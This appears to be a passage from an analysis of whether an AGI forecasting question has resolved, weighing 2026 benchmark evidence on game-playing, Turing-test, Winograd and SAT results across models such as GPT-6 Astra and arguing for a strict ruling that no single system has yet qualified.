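Knowing a game's strategy is often not enough to play it well. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Models receive the rulebook, a map and a card database, and play 10 or 30 games. Epoch AI tells them to take notes and aim for the highest possible score in the last fifth of the games.

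GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement over 30 games. All completed far fewer objectives than an expert human, who completed 20 of 21. They tried few of the possible card decks despite having many practice games. A strategy guide written with an experienced player's advice initially added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, but Epoch AI later found a larger effect with more specific, step-by-step instructions.

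This suggests that general models in mid-2026 were poor at learning from practice, at least in a long and unfamiliar game. If Astra has the same weakness, its success at *Montezuma's Revenge* probably depended heavily on what it already knew. But the test predates Astra, and there is good evidence that Astra learns better from practice.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Nearly 500 members of the public provided the baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the games were really new to Astra, a guide to them can't explain this result.

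The software around the model mattered a great deal. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that kept its earlier reasoning between requests. The same could be true of EBR-bench, which used a simple scaffold, though Epoch AI tried two more advanced ones with the older models and saw no significant improvement. The ARC-AGI-3 environments are also much shorter than *Earthborne Rangers*, which takes people two to four hours per game, so a model could be good at one kind of learning and bad at the other.

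A resolver should probably accept Astra's prior knowledge, because the question doesn't prohibit it and no modern language model could avoid it. To find out whether Astra can learn such a game, someone could rearrange the temple's rooms, change what the objects look like and compare its first hours of play with its last. That would be a better test of learning, but a different test from the one in the question.

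### Which model has passed which test?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, posted that AI had already met several of the question's criteria and that the Atari game remained. Blockchain News reports that he credited leading models such as GPT-3. Combining results from different models shows the progress of AI as a whole, but it can't resolve a question that requires one system to meet all the criteria. GPT-3 also scored only 77.7% on WinoGrande in its developers' tests, so it didn't meet that criterion under the "robust" standard.

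With Krug's video, the best evidence comes from at least four different models:

| Test | Best public result | Model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Judges chose it as the human 73% of the time | GPT-4.5 with a persona | Longer conversations |
| Winograd schemas | 96.1% on WinoGrande | ST-MoE, fine-tuned | A score of 90% from a model that passes the other tests |
| SAT mathematics | 700 out of 800 | GPT-4 | Images of the exam pages |
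| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Played through level 3 | GPT-6 Astra | A record of rooms, hours, inputs and scaffold |

No model version appears in more than one row. GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Astra all come from OpenAI, but they have different weights, so they aren't a "single unified software system".

AGI Society gives an example of the same mistake. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would therefore combine the abilities of two systems.

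Astra could still pass all of the tests. A strong new model can usually do what older models from the same company could, and this is almost certain for school mathematics. It is less certain for the Turing test, where a model's instructions and conversational style matter as much as its intelligence.

Astra would probably qualify as "unified" if one version passed every test. It can write explanations of its own answers and describe what is on a screen, which are the practical signs listed in the question. Using different prompts for the Turing test and the game wouldn't change this.

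### A strict and a lenient ruling

A strict resolver would rule that no system has qualified and leave the question open. This resolver would require one version of one system to pass all four tests, with documentation that each pass met the test's conditions.

A lenient resolver could rule that Astra qualifies. They would have to treat the older models' results as good evidence of what Astra can do, accept the pauses and prior knowledge, and assume that Astra explored or could easily explore the remaining rooms. The resolution date would then be in September 2026, whether they used OpenAI's announcement or Krug's video. The video's date is easier to defend because the video made the game result public.

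Such a retroactive ruling would surprise most forecasters. The latest forecast gave only a 25% probability to dates before 23 September 2026.

The strict ruling is better supported. No developer seems to have made the "confident credible statement" about these tests that could replace a demonstration. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. As AGI Society points out, neither specified a definition or a test. We therefore can't infer from Brockman's statement that he knows whether Astra can find all 24 rooms.

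The most important missing test is a Loebner-format Turing test of Astra, with conversations of about 25 minutes and judges who know how to question a chatbot. There should also be a complete log of the same version playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, either from a new run or from Krug's records if they are detailed enough. Testing that version on WinoGrande and a photographed SAT paper would take little extra work.

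If Astra passed all four tests in January 2027, resolvers could still disagree about the date. One might choose September 2026, when OpenAI announced the system, and another January 2027, when the public first learned that it could pass the Turing test. The wording requires a public description of both the system and its capabilities, so January would be the more natural reading unless OpenAI had credibly claimed the ability earlier.
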